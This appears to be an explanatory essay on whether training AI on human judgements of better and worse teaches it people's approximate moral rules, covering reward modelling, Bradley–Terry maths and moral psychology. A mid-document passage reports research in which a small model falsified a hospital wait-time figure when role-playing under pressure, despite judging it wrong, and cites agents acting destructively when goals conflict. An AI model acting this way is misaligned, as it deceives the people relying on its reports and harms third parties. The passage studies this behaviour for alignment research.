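# Training AI on human judgements of better and worse: does it acquire people's approximate rules about values?

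## What is the proposal, and what does it claim?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people want. In one approach, researchers ask many people which actions or outcomes are better and which are worse in particular cases, train a model on the answers, and hope that it will judge new cases as those people would. This approach is attractive because nobody has to write down what makes one thing better than another. But the model may learn to give the expected answers without learning whatever leads people to give them.

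Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell set out the reasoning in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), when both worked at OpenAI. They doubt that people's direct answers are reliable enough, and they spend most of the paper on a method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The plan to train on direct answers takes up only a few paragraphs near the start, but those paragraphs make several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

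### From rules to cases

Irving and Askell start from the premise that human values are too complex for simple rules. They use "values" to mean a person's full set of detailed preferences, rather than general goals such as happiness or loyalty, which are easy to name. In a 2018 talk in London, Askell took the rule "do not harm someone needlessly" as an example. Pushing someone over when you shake their hand harms them needlessly, but pushing them to the ground because a car is about to hit them does not. The difficulty is in programming the rule rather than in moral disagreement, since nearly everyone gets both cases right. A programmer would have to say what counts as harm, how a machine should recognise it, and when it is justified, for every situation the machine might meet.

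This is harder because applying a rule about values also depends on getting the facts right. A machine that cannot recognise gender cannot apply a rule that mentions it. Irving and Askell cite work by Buolamwini and Gebru on commercial gender classifiers, several of which misclassified 1% of white men but up to 34% of black women. A machine that relied on such a classifier to apply a rule would make mistakes even if the values in the rule were right.

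People who cannot state a rule may still be able to judge a case. A case judgement is a person's verdict on one described action, outcome or statement. Askell's simple sample questions ask whether someone would rather eat an omelette or 1,000 hot dogs, and whether it is better to give a particular family medicine or books. Both call for a pairwise comparison, a judgement that one of two options is better. Researchers can also ask for a graded judgement, a point on a scale such as very wrong to very good. Irving and Askell expect to need a great many answers, and cannot rule out tens of millions of short interactions with tens of thousands of people. They write that if the training works, the system will replicate human judgement about particular situations, and so have the same "fuzzy access to approximate rules" about values that people have.

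*What is ambitious value learning?*, a 2018 essay about learning people's goals from their behaviour, gives the case that learning from data avoids the difficulty of writing rules by hand. Small errors in a hand-written specification can have bad results, while machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis among a vast number. A commenter replied that training a machine on data about people is still a way of writing down what we want, and not a simple one, because people are inconsistent and many different goals fit the same behaviour. Asking people directly for their verdicts removes some of that guesswork, but any finite set of verdicts still fits many different rules, and the verdicts alone do not determine which one a model ends up following.

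### What the training consists of

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates what text is likely to come next. Its output depends on adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training means repeatedly running the program on examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired output, and changing the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Nobody enters rules into the model. If the trained model follows a rule, that is because the numbers that fit the examples also make it follow that rule.

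Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining they use large amounts of general text, and in fine-tuning they use a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. "Post-training" commonly means everything after pretraining, and developers increasingly focus there to improve their systems, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report. To check that a model has done more than memorise its examples, developers keep some out of training and use these held-out cases only to test it.

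In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) carried out a version of the plan. They fine-tuned a pretrained language model on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations, a number near the bottom of Irving and Askell's range. The resulting model, Delphi, gave the human verdict on 92.8% of held-out cases, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general model without this training. The held-out cases came from the same collection as the training examples, so the test covered new situations of a familiar sort. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so its score is weak evidence of what a current model learns from general text.

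Human answers are slow and expensive to collect, while general text is cheap. Irving and Askell say that, ideally, a model would use the text only as information about the world, then use the human answers to separate the good patterns from the bad. For example, it would learn from books that people cry at bad news and that weddings are hard to postpone, and from people's answers that spoiling a wedding for no reason is bad.

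Books and web pages are full of praise, blame and advice, and a model learns from these during pretraining as well as from the facts. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports from earlier work on several small open models that a broad representation of moral matters forms during pretraining, before any fine-tuning. So when a fine-tuned model agrees with people, the human answers it was trained on may be only part of the reason.

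The answers depend on facts as well as values. Irving and Askell imagine a system that learns to say things, and list some statements that people would mark as better: "rain falls from clouds", "rain is good for plants", "many people dislike rain". The first is a plain fact, the second is a fact about plants despite the word "good", and the third reports an attitude that the judge need not share. People would prefer all three to "rain falls upwards" because they are true. In other cases "better" will mean kinder, fairer or more useful, but the label will look the same. So when a model gives the wrong verdict, we can't tell from the label whether it has a fact or a value wrong.

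*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that Delphi's data mixed medical advice and religious prescriptions with moral judgements. Asked about drinking coffee if you are Mormon, Delphi answered "you shouldn't", which presumably reflects a rule of one church. Even "should I do my homework?" has several readings, since the answer can depend on what you want, what you are trying to achieve, or what the rules require. Delphi's critics say only the last could make it an ethical question. Irving and Askell openly accept mixing fact and value, but confusion between different kinds of "should" is a further problem, and collecting more answers to the same ambiguous question would not solve it.

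### An approximate rule at work

Most people would accept both "do not lie" and "do not hurt the people you love", but the two rules can conflict in everyday life. Suppose a friend asks whether she looks all right, and she does not. Many people think sparing her feelings is not enough reason to lie, according to research by Emma Levine that Chicago Booth describes. The case for honesty is stronger if the friend is still at home and has time to change, and one participant in Levine's experiments wanted the truth then. The same participant did not want it once at the bar, because nothing could be done and an honest answer would only ruin the night.

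If the speaker lies because he enjoys seeing her look foolish, the verdict should reverse again. *I Like the Food You Made!* cites cross-cultural research showing that people find lies told for another's benefit more acceptable than selfish ones. Levine and Schweitzer (2014), in *Are liars ethical?*, even found that people see those who lie to help others as more moral than honest people. The verdict stays the same if we add that all this happens on a Tuesday.

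Levine measured one such shift. Participants read about a manager who has a list of employees to lay off within a month. One of these employees drops in on a Friday afternoon to ask for news. Just under 23% said the manager could acceptably lie, but 52% did when the story added that the employee was getting married the next day. Levine argues that people accept a lie when the truth would cause "unnecessary harm", which depends on how much pain the truth would bring and whether the hearer could learn from it or use it later. Levine (2022), in *Community standards of deception*, identifies eight such standards, including ones for people who are near death and for matters the hearer cannot control. Most people follow these standards and recognise them when they hear them, but nobody had codified them before.

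That is close to a definition of an approximate rule, which is a regularity that a person's judgements mostly follow, with exceptions and vague edges, and that the person may be unable to state. The 52% shows this vagueness. People divide almost evenly when the wedding is in the story, so a model has no single human verdict to match. Levine's results also show that unstated rules can sometimes be put into words, though it took a series of experiments with hundreds of participants to do this for eight rules about one topic.

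Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, call a detail a strengthener if it supports the default verdict on a situation and a weakener if it undermines it. Protecting a friend's life weakens the verdict that lying to a friend is wrong. Offering someone coffee is nice, and more so if that person is a colleague, but it is irresponsible if that person is a toddler. To find out which details people want to know, they showed each of 6,425 situations to five people and asked each person for one clarifying question. More than one person wrote exactly the same question in only 10% of the situations. Some of that variety is only in the wording (three of the five questions about tipping concerned the quality of the service). Even so, it is hard to see how anyone would list all the relevant details in advance, and this is the best reason for wanting a model to learn them from cases.

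### Agreement, rule match and action

Irving and Askell connect replicating people's judgements to having their approximate rules only with the word "thus". In the next sentence they add that the system should learn to propose actions, so that it can both perform a task and judge the performance. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), which announced the paper, describes the last step more bluntly as optimising AI systems to do well according to models trained on people's answers. The plan therefore needs a model to agree with people, follow the same rules as they do, and act accordingly, and success at any one of these does not guarantee success at the next.

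Agreement is how often a model's verdict on a case matches people's verdict, and testing the model on held-out cases measures it directly. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar write in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus primarily on whether models can match human judgements. But a model can score high without having learned people's approximate rule. Suppose a test has 100 cases of lying, of which people condemn 90 and excuse ten. A model that has learned only "lying is wrong" scores 90% and gets every exception wrong.

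Rule match is the stronger property that the model's verdict changes when, and only when, people's verdict would change. A tester can look for it by changing a single detail of a situation and comparing how the model's verdict and people's verdicts change. Delphi got some of these cases right. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Testing the "only when" half requires changing details that shouldn't affect the verdict. The philosopher Joshua May, in an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), contrasts details that matter, such as whether a lie to one's spouse is part of a surprise party, with details that don't, such as whether the deceit happens on a Monday or a Tuesday. May and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere also describe models that gave opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed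 from multiple choice to a short open reply. Such models fail the "only when" half even if they score well on held-out cases.

May's own standard is moral competence, which requires more than rule match. A morally competent model can give appropriate answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations. This is hard to test because it is difficult to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), following Haas and colleagues, calls this the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) adds the worry that a model which only imitates moral reasoning lacks stable commitments. Rule match concerns only verdicts, and a model could have it for reasons quite unlike a person's. It is therefore easier to test than moral competence, although no finite set of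 altered cases can establish it for all the situations a system will meet.

Whether a model acts on its judgements is a separate question, which has to be tested by observing what it does. Reblitz-Richardson gave models 248 scenarios, each in two separate calls. In one call the model said which option a person in the story should choose, and in the other it played that person and made the choice. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes, and a bonus that pays for Dana's job requires a figure below 30. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently picked the honest entry when judging, but entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs when acting as Dana. About one time in five, across the scenarios that passed screening, it took the action it had judged to be wrong. It did so less often when the pressure was removed from the story.

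The test detected no such gap in other models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 share the same pretrained Llama model but differ in their later training. Only the first had the gap, so the later training must have made the difference. These are small models, however, and the judge could reason in writing before answering while the actor had to reply with a single letter. Some of the gap may therefore come from the judge's extra reasoning. Still, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in stress tests of autonomous agents, where models that score well on judgement benchmarks can act destructively when goals conflict or others apply social pressure.

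Reblitz-Richardson compared each model's actions with the model's own verdicts, not with people's, so closing the gap would make a model consistent but not necessarily right. Letting OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 reason about the stakes before acting brought their choices closer to their own judgements. But in other scenarios, where obeying a written approval rule would harm an absent third party and many people would make an exception, the same kind of reasoning moved OLMo-3 towards obeying the rule.

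## How do judgements become a training signal?

Training needs a number for how wrong the model's output is, so researchers have to convert people's judgements into one. They decide what form people's answers can take, and then how to calculate from those answers an error that training can reduce. Both decisions limit how much of a person's approximate rule the model can learn.

### Four forms of answer

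In the earlier example of the woman at the bar, whose friend falsely tells her she looks fine, a researcher could ask people to label the lie acceptable or wrong. The program gives each label a probability, and its error is larger the less probability it gave to the label the person chose. But a barely acceptable lie gets the same label as one nobody would question. Two people who think the lie is equally bad may also label it differently because they have different thresholds for what is acceptable.

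Graded judgements show how far an action is from the line between good and bad. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) collected people's morality scores for short descriptions of actions and used them directly as rewards. In each of 1,000 rounds, their program chose among ten actions drawn at random from fifty and received a reward close to the score people had given that action. Because the scale has a midpoint, the researchers could also count how often the program chose a bad action, meaning one scored below 50.

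When people grade, one person's 60 may be another's 80. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human judgements, and found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. With a simulated judge that made no mistakes, comparisons still worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. Neither format was consistently better on the games.

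A pairwise comparison needs no shared scale. Someone can say that the lie at the bar is more acceptable than a manager's lie about layoffs without deciding which lies are acceptable. But the answer leaves out how much better the chosen option is and whether either is acceptable, so a judge who would forbid both lies can give the same answer as one who would allow both. It also omits the judge's reasons. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, point out that someone comparing two chatbot replies may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, while the program receives only the choice.

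Christiano and colleagues also let their judges mark two options as equally good or as impossible to compare. They counted a tie as half a vote for each option and left the incomparable pairs out of the dataset. Leaving these pairs out matters little when the options are video clips of a robot, but when the judgements are about values, the pairs that people cannot compare may be some of the most interesting.

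Short free-text answers can keep information that the other formats lose. "Fine, but tell her if she can still go home and change" gives both a verdict and the condition it depends on. A language model can learn to produce such answers word by word, but its error then depends on the wording, so "fine" and "no harm in it" count as different answers. People seldom choose the same words, as Pyatkin and colleagues found with clarifying questions, so somebody has to sort the answers into categories to count how many people agree.

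In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, sometimes by choosing between two pieces and sometimes by scoring a piece against a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each. The researchers had varied the instructions to a single model to produce work at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers recovered the intended order better by comparing pieces than by applying written criteria. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with that order and 0 is no relation, comparisons averaged 0.91 and rubrics 0.15, and comparisons took less than half the time. When judgements were assessed one at a time, the gap was smaller, at 67% against 54%. A single comparison was therefore still unreliable, and the clear order came from combining several. Different rubrics might have done better, and the result may not carry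 over from legal drafting to ethics.

### From choices to scores

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to use comparisons to measure things that have no natural unit, such as how extreme a statement about capital punishment is. He supposed that a person's impression of each statement varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value. If the typical values of two statements are close together, people's choices between them will split almost evenly, and if they are far apart, nearly everyone will choose the same one. The split therefore measures the distance between the statements. Inconsistent answers are useful because if everyone always made the same choice, the answers would show the order of the statements but not how far apart they are.

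In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo used a similar idea to rank chess players, and in 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version that now carries their names. The Bradley–Terry model is the assumption that each option has a score and that the chance of its being preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores. If *s* stands for the score, the chance that people prefer A to B is

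$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

When the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The Elo ratings of chess players use the same curve with different units.

Suppose people compare three lies, two at a time, and choose the more acceptable one in each pair. In Bar, the friend says the woman looks fine. In Wedding, a manager hides a coming layoff from an employee who is getting married the next day. In Office, the manager tells the same lie to an employee with no such plans. If the scores for Bar, Wedding and Office are 2, 1 and 0, the model predicts that 73% of people will choose Bar over Wedding, 73% Wedding over Office, and 88% Bar over Office.

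The third prediction follows from the other two, so if the assumption holds, researchers can ask about a small share of the possible pairs and work out the rest. This saves many questions, because a thousand situations form almost half a million pairs.

Scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same predictions as scores of 2, 1 and 0, since only the gaps matter. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the data determine the scores only up to an added constant. No score marks the point where a lie becomes wrong, so a system that has to decide whether to lie at all needs that information from somewhere else.

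### What one new comparison does

To find the scores, researchers start with arbitrary ones and reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model gave a low probability to what people chose. For one comparison, the logistic loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

The loss is 0.31 if a judge chooses Bar over Wedding, the choice the model rated more likely, and 1.31 if the judge chooses Wedding. Over many answers, the total loss is smallest when the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as the scores allow. If 73 of 100 people choose Bar over Wedding, the best fit puts Bar's score almost exactly 1 above Wedding's.

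Each training step raises the chosen option's score and lowers the rejected option's score by the same amount. That amount is the step size multiplied by the probability the model had given to the rejected option. With a step size of 0.5, which is much larger than usual, each score moves by 0.5 × 0.27, or about 0.13, if the judge chooses Bar. If the judge chooses Wedding, each score moves by 0.5 × 0.73, or about 0.37, so Bar falls to 1.63 and Wedding rises to 1.37.

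| Prediction | Before | If the judge chooses Bar | If the judge chooses Wedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar over Wedding | 73% | 78% | 57% |
| Wedding over Office | 73% | 70% | 80% |
| Bar over Office | 88% | 89% | 84% |

The surprising answer has the bigger effect, and it also changes the predictions for two pairs that the judge never saw.

A list of scores covers only the situations on it, so researchers train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to give each option a score. They usually take a pretrained language model and alter it to read a text and output a single number. The loss stays the same, but each training step now changes the model's adjustable numbers, which also changes the scores of every other text.

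This is how a verdict on one case can carry over to new ones, but it is also how the model may learn a different rule from the one people follow. Training might raise the score of Wedding by raising the score of any lie that spares someone pain on a day they cannot repeat, or of any story with a wedding in it. Both changes reduce the loss on this comparison equally, so only other comparisons can distinguish them, such as one that mentions a wedding unrelated to the lie.

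### From scores to actions

Scores only rank options. To train a system to act, researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward for each, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Normally a programmer writes the rule for the reward. Christiano and colleagues replaced that rule with a reward model fitted to human comparisons.

Three processes ran at the same time. The program acted in a simulated world and adjusted its behaviour to increase its predicted reward. Human judges compared some of that behaviour in pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to choose. The reward model was repeatedly refitted to all the choices so far. The judges chose between whole clips, but the program needed a reward at every moment, so the researchers added up the reward model's scores for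 each moment in a clip and put the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. They also allowed a 10% chance that a judge answered at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when one option is plainly better.

In eight simulated robot tasks, programs trained on 700 comparisons per task nearly matched programs trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder, and the results were mixed even with 5,500 comparisons. In Q*bert, the program never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, although nobody had written a reward for backflips.

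In the driving game Enduro, the program trained on human choices between clips beat the one trained on the game's own score. A program that starts by acting at random seldom passes another car, so it seldom scores. The judges tended to reward any progress towards passing, which gave the program something to learn from. The program learned a standard that the game's score didn't include, from the judges' choices alone. This is encouraging for the larger plan of teaching AI people's values in the same way, although progress in a car race is much easier to see than whether a lie is justified.

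The judges in these experiments kept comparing clips throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues instead used only comparisons collected at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Early clips show poor play, so the judges' answers contain little information about how to compare two players who never miss. The reward model's scores for such players are therefore guesses, and the program is trained on them.

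In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell write that the questions people are asked must change as the system learns new types of action, because a model of better and worse is accurate only where it has applicable data to generalise from. For a system that handles other people's messages, early questions might compare blunt and polite replies. If the system later learns to withhold a message until the reader is in a better mood, the earlier answers won't cover this, and somebody has to notice the new behaviour and ask about it.

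Pukdee and colleagues measured a similar effect in text. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of several public collections, and tested them all on general requests to chatbots. The model trained on comparisons from the same collection as the test ranked 82% of pairs correctly, while models trained on two collections that emphasise safety ranked 74% and 75% correctly. Another reward model supplied the "correct" answers, so these figures don't measure agreement with people, but they show that a reward model can be less accurate on a different kind of question. Asking new questions during training also limits overoptimisation, in which a system's learned score keeps rising while what people value levels off or declines.

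### When no set of scores fits

People's choices may not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose someone has cooked you a soup with too much salt, and you could say (A) "it's too salty", (B) "it's a bit salty for me" or (C) "it's an unusual recipe". A judge prefers the more honest reply unless the other is clearly kinder. B is only slightly kinder than A, and C is only slightly kinder than B, so the judge chooses A over B and B over C. But C is clearly kinder than A, so the judge chooses C over A.

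The judge's rule is simple and quite sensible, but it leads the judge to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can match that circle. A group can also produce a circle when each member is consistent. If a third of people rank the replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A.

Pukdee and colleagues proved what the usual training finds in such cases. Let *p* be the observed rate at which people choose one option over another, *q* the rate that the scores predict, and *w* the share of all comparisons that were about that pair. Apart from a constant that the scores cannot change, the average loss equals

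$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} w \left[\, p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} \,\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted rate equals the observed rate and grows as they move apart. Training therefore finds the scores whose predicted rates come closest to people's preference rates, with errors counting more on pairs that people compared more often. If some set of scores reproduces all the rates, training with enough data will find it.

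Suppose the soup judge sometimes slips, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and researchers ask about all three pairs equally often. If the scores start equal, the model predicts 50% for each pair. A beats B 20 percentage points more often than predicted, which pushes A's score up, but A also loses to C 20 points more often than predicted, which pushes it down by the same amount. The same holds for B and C, so no score changes. The loss has only one lowest point, apart from adding a constant to every score, so equal scores are the best fit. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, although the judge has a clear preference in each, and collecting more answers will not help.

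The weights can make the model's predictions worse. If researchers ask only about A against B and B against C, the scores fit the judgements perfectly, with a gap of 0.85 in each pair. The model then predicts that the judge will choose A over C 84% of the time, but the true figure is 30%. Nothing in the training data would reveal this mistake. If the data included all three pairs, the model would predict even odds for each.

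Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data with known true rates. With about 131,000 comparisons, the predicted rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the Bradley–Terry assumption held and by 6.6 when it did not. The learned scores came about equally close to their target in both cases, so that closeness doesn't show that the scores describe people's preferences well.

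They also warn that the assumption becomes doubtful when the better option in each pair is an edited copy of the worse one. But comparing two stories that differ in one detail is the most direct way to find out whether that detail matters to people. Researchers who collect many such pairs may have good evidence about people's rules but a model poorly suited to using it.

How often real moral judgements are circular is an empirical question, and a model that scores most pairs correctly may still be useful. But the soup example shows that a model can agree with most judgements without matching the rule behind them, even when the data are plentiful and free of noise. Researchers have proposed models that can represent circular preferences, for instance by reading both options together. However, reinforcement learning usually needs a single score to increase, and circular preferences have no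 highest-ranked option.

### What laboratories use now

In the 2017 experiments, the reward came entirely from human comparisons. AI companies now combine these comparisons with other signals, and their documents are clearer about which signals they use than about how much weight each one gets.

Anthropic moved part of the judging to AI in 2023. It had a model, rather than people, choose the less harmful of two replies according to a list of written principles, and trained on those choices. Anthropic reported that the resulting model had received no human data on harmlessness. In January 2026 the company replaced the list with a long "constitution" that explains the reasons behind its principles. Anthropic says that Claude uses this document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and that the company can train later versions on the results. Anthropic has also trained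 models on AI-written documents about the constitution, and found that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. People are still involved, and the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" first among the tasks Anthropic gives to crowd workers.

Google is more open about using human comparisons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data in post-training, along with instruction-following examples and reinforcement learning data, and Google's (2026) summary of Gemini's training data repeats the list. Google also lets customers tune Gemini models on pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes this method as a way to handle preferences that are hard to define with labels. The tuning makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely.

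OpenAI's own account puts more weight on written policies. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that learning to reason through reinforcement learning allows OpenAI's models to follow specific guidelines, and it credits better alignment partly to changes in how OpenAI grades answers during that training. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions conversations with users, material from vendors and experienced professionals, and text generated by OpenAI's earlier models, but has no separate entry for comparisons. The European form used for the summary has no field for comparisons, and they could be part of the user or vendor data, so their absence is weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped using them.

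In mathematics or programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, and that check can supply the reward. Yang and colleagues describe comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where no such check exists. A rubric is closer to a written rule than a comparison is, because somebody has to decide in advance what counts. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tested how well rubrics predict people's choices between long research reports. General rubrics written by people did little better than chance. A model trained on human preferences to write a new rubric for each request reached a still modest accuracy of about 65%. The model learned from comparisons which criteria to write down, so comparisons and rubrics can be used together.

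A label from an AI is also a verdict on a case, but the AI reaches it by applying principles that laboratory staff wrote. Commercial models are trained on a mix of many signals, so their agreement with people is weak evidence of what human judgements of cases contributed. Models such as Delphi, whose fine-tuning data are known, are more useful for studying that contribution.

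## How rule-like and how stable are people's own judgements?

A model trained on people's judgements can learn only the regularities those judgements contain. If people decided each case by whim, the model could learn nothing that would help with the next one. It can therefore acquire people's rules about values only if people follow such rules, even unstated ones, and keep to them fairly steadily. Psychologists have tested both conditions, mostly in research unrelated to AI.

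### Principles that people follow, state or disown

*The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) tested three principles: that causing harm is worse than letting it happen, that harm intended as a means to a goal is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect, and that harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it.

They wrote pairs of stories that differ in only one of these respects. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a moving boxcar, which slows it and saves five people. Frank does the same by pushing the man. Jeff lets the man fall by not pulling a lever that would save him. Dennis diverts the boxcar onto a side track to save the five, and the lever also drops the man in front of it there. The researchers asked 332 people to rate such stories, one at a time, on a seven-point scale from forbidden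 to obligatory. In 17 of 18 pairs, the average ratings differed significantly in the direction the principle predicts. In the remaining pair, the difference was in the same direction but not significant.

The researchers then showed people pairs of stories that they had rated differently and asked them why. The share of explanations that named a difference that could account for the ratings was 81% for pairs about acting and failing to act, 60% for physical contact and only 32% for intention. In 22% of the explanations for the intention pairs, people said they were unsure how to justify their ratings, and in 17% they denied any moral difference between the two stories. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) reported the same kind of gap between judgements and justifications for the intention principle in a large web-based sample.

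These percentages probably overstate how well people understand their own judgements. A quarter of the participants in the 2006 study had studied moral philosophy, and someone who gives a good explanation may have worked it out only when asked.

The intention principle is the sort of rule that training on human judgements is meant to capture, because people apply it consistently but few can put it into words. Physical contact is a harder case because people could often identify it as the difference that had influenced their judgements, but some then rejected it, including one who felt "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive". A model trained on those ratings would learn a rule that some of the raters reject.

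Even the principles that people could state were tendencies of varying strength. The difference between acting and failing to act changed ratings by 1.69 points on the seven-point scale in one pair of stories, but by only 0.26 in another. These principles may also not be specific to morality. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between act and omission, and between means and side effect, also affect how people think about non-moral matters, and seem to influence moral judgement through that non-moral thinking. If so, a model would need to learn what people count as doing or intending something before it could match their moral judgements.

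### When people let someone break a rule

Most people know the rule against jumping a queue, and most can think of exceptions. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules*, asked 301 people about 25 reasons for going to the front at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. People did not always refuse, so "no cutting in line" does not fully predict their judgements. A better rule is that you may skip the queue if you don't want the main thing it is for. Under that rule, a customer who needs a new spoon could go to the front, but one who wants another soda could not.

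This rule fails too. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022), which draws on the same line of experiments, reports that 88% of people would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order first, although the queue is for ordering food. Only 5% would let a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours go to the front.

Awad and colleagues also asked people how much better or worse off each person would be, and what would happen if everyone in that situation skipped the queue. Answers to the last question were the most closely related to people's verdicts. *When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Tan and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with short clips of a game in which eight characters queue for water. In one clip, a character leaves the queue and sneaks in ahead. Viewers judged this wrong, even though it raises the group's total welfare and slows the others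 only a little. If all eight had headed straight for the water, they would have got in one another's way. Across 39 maps, both this imagined outcome and the actual one helped to explain people's verdicts.

People can also judge situations they have never met. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) described a wealthy stranger who offers a man called Hank money to interfere with his neighbour's property, for example by painting the mailbox blue or demolishing the house. Each of 360 people saw either one sum, from $100 to $1 million, or a threat to kill Hank's son, and judged ten kinds of damage. More people accepted the deal as the offer rose, and fewer as the damage grew. Jin and colleagues report acceptance ranging from 3%, for breaking all the neighbour's windows for $100, to 87%, for painting over a mural by the neighbour's daughter to save Hank's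 son.

Suppose an eccentric millionaire offers Hank money to paint his neighbour's mailbox. Nobody has a ready-made rule for this case, so people must judge it by something more general. Levine and colleagues think people imagine a negotiation, and judge that Hank may paint the mailbox if the neighbour would have agreed to it for a share of the money. But a rule of maximising total benefit predicts the same yes and no answers. To tell the two apart, the researchers had to ask how much of the money Hank owes the neighbour. A model trained only on judgements of whether Hank may paint the mailbox would lack this evidence and could learn either rule.

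In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd objects that the idea that people judge by imagined agreement does not easily explain their judgements about animals and future generations, and that theories based on duties or consequences can explain more than Levine and others allow. A theory of bargaining more easily explains judgements about cases such as mailboxes and deli queues.

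The smooth trends also hide the almost 60% of Levine's participants who rejected every deal they saw. Some of them may believe that nobody should touch a neighbour's property, whatever the reward. But each person was offered only one sum of money, so somebody who refused ten times at $100 might have accepted at $1 million. A model fitted to everyone's answers would learn a gradual trade-off between money and damage, which may describe the group as a whole but not how most of its members judge.

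### Is there a fixed set of rules to learn?

Philosophers disagree about how far good judgement follows a pattern. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises, repairing wrongs, returning favours, helping people and not harming them. Each holds other things being equal. If you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, you may break the promise to prevent a serious accident, but the promise still counts for something, and you owe the friend some amends. Ross thought that people have to weigh conflicting duties in each case, because no formula can rank them.

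Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, denies that a consideration must always count in the same direction. Normally, having borrowed a book from someone is a reason to return it to him. But if you find out that he stole it from the library, Dancy says, you have no reason at all to return it to him, not even a weak one that the library's claim outweighs. Likewise, lying usually counts against an action, but in a game of bluff it may not. On this view, good judgement doesn't depend on any fixed set of rules, however long.

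A defender of Ross can answer that Dancy has described the duties carelessly. Perhaps the duty is to return things to their rightful owner, and perhaps lying counts against an action only where people are entitled to expect the truth. Dancy can reply that each revised duty is open to new exceptions. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the list of qualifications ever ends, which no finite number of examples can settle.

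Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that right actions must have some pattern in common, because children learn from a limited number of examples how to apply the word "right" to new ones, and nobody could do that without a pattern. A particularist can reply that people learn by noticing resemblances to earlier cases, and that resemblance does not require any feature to carry the same weight in every case.

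The two views lead to different expectations for a trained model. On the simplest reading of Ross, a model needs to learn which features matter, in which direction, and roughly how much. If there are 20 features, each present or absent, it needs about 20 weights, and what it learns about promises in one setting will carry over to others. If Dancy is right, the effect of a feature can depend on all the others, and 20 features have more than a million combinations. Particularists don't think every combination is unpredictable, and a flexible enough model could still learn a great deal. But its good performance on familiar combinations would be weaker evidence about how it will do on unfamiliar ones, because a new detail might change how the other details affect the judgement.

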